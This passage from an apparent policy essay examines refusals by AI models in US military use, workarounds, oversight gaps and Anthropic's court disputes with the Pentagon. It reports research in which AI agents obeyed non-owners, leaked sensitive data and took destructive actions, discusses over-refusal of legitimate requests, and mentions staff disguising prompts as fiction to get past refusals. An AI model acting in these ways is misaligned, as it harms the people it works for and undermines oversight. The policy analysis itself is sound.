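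These agreements show demand, but they don't show that specialised models reduce workarounds. Defense One also reports that the best-known models reject military commanders' orders some 98% of the time, citing a paper that EdgeRunner's founder co-wrote. This misreads the refusal study, which involved no orders from commanders. The highest refusal rate for any model was 98.2%, on questions chosen to provoke refusals. A buyer who believed Defense One's claim would greatly overestimate what a specialised model could fix.

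A model labeled as military won't necessarily refuse less often either. EdgeRunner's own 20B model refused nearly all of the veterans' questions until the company altered it, and the alterations made it somewhat less accurate.

An offline model at least prevents the supplier from changing its behaviour remotely. Defense One reports that EdgeRunner designed its agents to be auditable and to need the operator's permission before choosing a strategy. That would help with accountability if the logs are complete and someone collects them from each ship, but the article describes no independent test.

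Excessive obedience also does more harm when the model is an agent. Defense One cites researchers from Harvard, MIT and elsewhere who found that agents built on general-purpose models sometimes obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and took destructive actions. The article presents this as a reason to prefer EdgeRunner's approach, but training a model to refuse less would not fix excessive obedience and could make it worse. A military agent that seldom refuses needs other limits, such as a short list of systems it can alter.

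### Bans, blocks and monitoring

The June 2026 counterintelligence bulletin on shadow AI advises organisations to ban, block and monitor unapproved tools. These measures make outside tools riskier or less convenient, but they don't address the refusal that led someone to seek a workaround. They also don't stop people from disguising prompts on GenAI.mil, because it is an approved tool.

The ban on Claude, the largest recent test, shows that a ban can change official systems when replacements exist and senior leaders are watching. Its effect on individuals is less clear, because some staff complied and others delayed the change.

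It is plausible that people hide their AI use when tools are banned and no good approved one is available. The case of the official who paid for Claude privately and the Air Force's reasons for launching its own chatbot both support this, but neither shows how often it happens.

Blocking also depends on acting quickly and knowing what to block, as the Pentagon's slow response to DeepSeek showed. A network block would not have stopped anyone from running a copy offline on a laptop.

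Monitoring is uncertain even for AI that the department has approved. *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that when GAO surveyed ten defence organisations about one AI use each, three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs. The ten uses were hand-picked and can't represent the whole department, but if the people responsible for an approved system don't know whether anyone monitors it, they are unlikely to be watching for private ones.

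Monitoring can also backfire if it is used only to punish. Suppose an administrator searches the logs for staff who pretended to be novelists and disciplines them all. Staff will learn to write less obvious cover stories, and the department will lose its best evidence of which legitimate requests the model refuses.

### An approved way around a refusal

If a model refuses an officer's request for a summary at nine in the evening, the officer may still need it before a patrol leaves at six the next morning. A process for reviewing exceptions would let the officer report the refusal, explain the task truthfully and get a decision from someone authorized to make it.

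Several existing arrangements resemble part of this, including CISA's temporary exceptions for ChatGPT, the waivers Congress allows for DeepSeek, and the Pentagon board that can waive rules slowing AI adoption. All three make exceptions to rules about tools, but the officer needs an exception for a request.

Suppliers have come closer in cybersecurity, where the same knowledge helps attackers and defenders. In June 2026 the US government let Anthropic release Claude Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies, according to ThreatBeat's *Cyber Briefing* (2026), which cites Semafor. The government had imposed export controls on the model two weeks earlier. By November, Anthropic was offering one underlying model in two forms, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards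 on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

Under this arrangement, access depends on the customer's identity, which the supplier can check, rather than on what someone types. This avoids the problem with typed claims of authorisation in the student cyber competition, because an approved organisation's account would be much harder for an attacker to fake. The drawback is that approval covers everyone at the organisation for a long time, including anyone who later misuses the access.

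The department could apply the same principle to its own staff. It might give analysts who study roadside bombs a version of the model that answers questions about them, and keep the stricter version for everyone else. That would eliminate most of the refusals these analysts get, without anyone having to review each one.

Other refusals would still need human review. In the simplest version, a button beside the refusal would send the prompt and a short explanation to a reviewer, who could uphold the refusal, run the request on a less restricted model, or ask the administrators to fix the system prompt. For urgent work, the system could answer at once and a reviewer could check the request afterwards. Many hospital record systems have a similar "break the glass" function, which lets a doctor open a restricted file in an emergency but records the reason for a later check.

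Reviewing reported refusals could take a lot of work. In the earlier illustration of 85,000 refusals a week on GenAI.mil, if users reported 5% of them and each report took ten minutes to review, the department would need about 700 hours of review a week, or 18 full-time reviewers. With too few reviewers, the queue would grow, and officers with a deadline would go back to workarounds such as posing as a novelist.

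AI companies could use these reports. Anthropic used government feedback to build Claude Gov, and OpenAI says its cleared researchers will help improve its systems over time. A hundred reports of the same mistaken refusal could lead to one fix for everybody, which no private workaround can do. But the Army's experience with impossible training requirements suggests that staff will report refusals only if doing so is quick and doesn't get them into trouble.

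### Three of ten posts

The Pentagon office best placed to run such a process is short of staff. The Responsible AI Division, part of the department's AI office (CDAO), is responsible for building trust in AI through assessment, testing and monitoring. A 2023 memo authorised ten posts for responsible AI, including one for an AI ethicist. Oliverio reported in October 2026, citing a GAO review, that only three were filled as of February. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of the review, adds that CDAO was unlikely to fill the vacancies while it reorganised.

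The department's main working group on responsible AI also stopped meeting from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Staff from four defence organisations told GAO they could have used help with problems they ran into during the gap. GAO warned that the group could stop meeting again because it still had no charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet.

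As of April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete. The department agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the group a charter and address the division's staffing needs.

The Pentagon has three people working on oversight in a central office, but it leaves most of the work to the services and agencies. Nine of the ten organisations in GAO's survey had set up oversight bodies or taken steps towards them. Some still lacked basic means of oversight. The Marine Corps said that responsible-AI tools were unavailable on classified networks, and the Air Force said that the data and algorithms behind suppliers' models were not transparent enough.

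In August 2025, the reorganisation also moved CDAO under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. It had previously reported directly to the deputy secretary. Michael is the official who has argued most publicly against suppliers' limits on military AI.

### Who should decide what the model will do?

In January 2026 American forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic then asked Palantir whether the operation had used Claude. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, reports that Anthropic described the question as routine, while the Pentagon took it as a possible threat to its access to Claude. Michael recalled worrying that in the next operation the software might go down, or "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened", putting people at risk. He did not say that Claude had refused anything during the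 raid.

Michael's worry combines several problems with different solutions. A backup system protects against an outage. Retraining or a different model can prevent a refusal. A contract can stop the supplier from objecting to a lawful use or withdrawing the service over it. Michael wants several suppliers on the same terms, which would help a great deal with outages and withdrawals but less with refusals, because models from different companies may refuse the same request.

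Anthropic's contract limits concerned autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Our officer's summary involves neither, so the officer could comply with the contract and still receive a refusal. Claude Gov shows that the company could reduce refusals without giving up its contract limits.

Michael says in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’* that the department wants guardrails "tuned for military applications". But he objects to a company adding rules beyond those that Congress and government agencies have made, which he calls undemocratic. Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, wrote in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

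Anthropic's argument is partly about reliability. Anthropic says Claude is not ready for safe use in fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance, while the department says that it, not a private company, must decide which functions are safe. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarised both positions in its *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*.

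Michael's argument is strong on what the armed forces should be allowed to do, since voters can't remove a company's executives. It is weaker on whether the model works, because a law that permits a use doesn't make the model good at it. A supplier can warn the military about a model's failures without having a veto over its use. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, told DefenseScoop that the technology "fails in unpredictable ways" and that she hoped Anthropic was asking about its use to help the military use it safely.

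Khlaaf has warned about missing safeguards, but she also told The Intercept that companies should not make decisions in war that are a state's responsibility, including which guardrails constrain its forces.

OpenAI tried to satisfy both sides with a contract that allows "all lawful purposes" but bars the company's system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The department writes that policy and is revising it. OpenAI says the contract holds the department to the rules in force at signing, even if they later change. The Intercept reads the deal as ultimately allowing anything the government considers legal. The revised weapons directive could show which reading is correct, but only if someone outside the department learns how the department applies the contract.

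### The Anthropic court cases

After the negotiations failed, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The company challenged the labels in two courts, which have so far issued conflicting rulings.

On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic, finding that its designation as a supply chain risk was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her order permanently blocks the measures that Anthropic challenged, but the Pentagon can still stop using Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). Fortune (2026) said the government was likely to fight the ruling.

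On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The supply-chain security law it applied covers the risk that someone will sabotage a product or otherwise manipulate it to disrupt its use. The majority found ample support for the Pentagon's decision in two facts. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had stopped some government tasks, and a separate dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation had left the department unsure whether the model would perform as needed.

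The court described contract limits and model refusals separately, but counted both towards the same security risk. That could matter to every supplier that trains a model to refuse. OpenAI also keeps control of its safeguards and can update them, but the Pentagon has not called OpenAI a risk, perhaps because the company accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording. When the court rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim, it held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential.

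On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. In mid-November, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing.

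The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive branch, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. Until the court decides, suppliers have a commercial reason to keep refusals rare in models they sell to the Pentagon, and perhaps to avoid asking how the Pentagon uses them.
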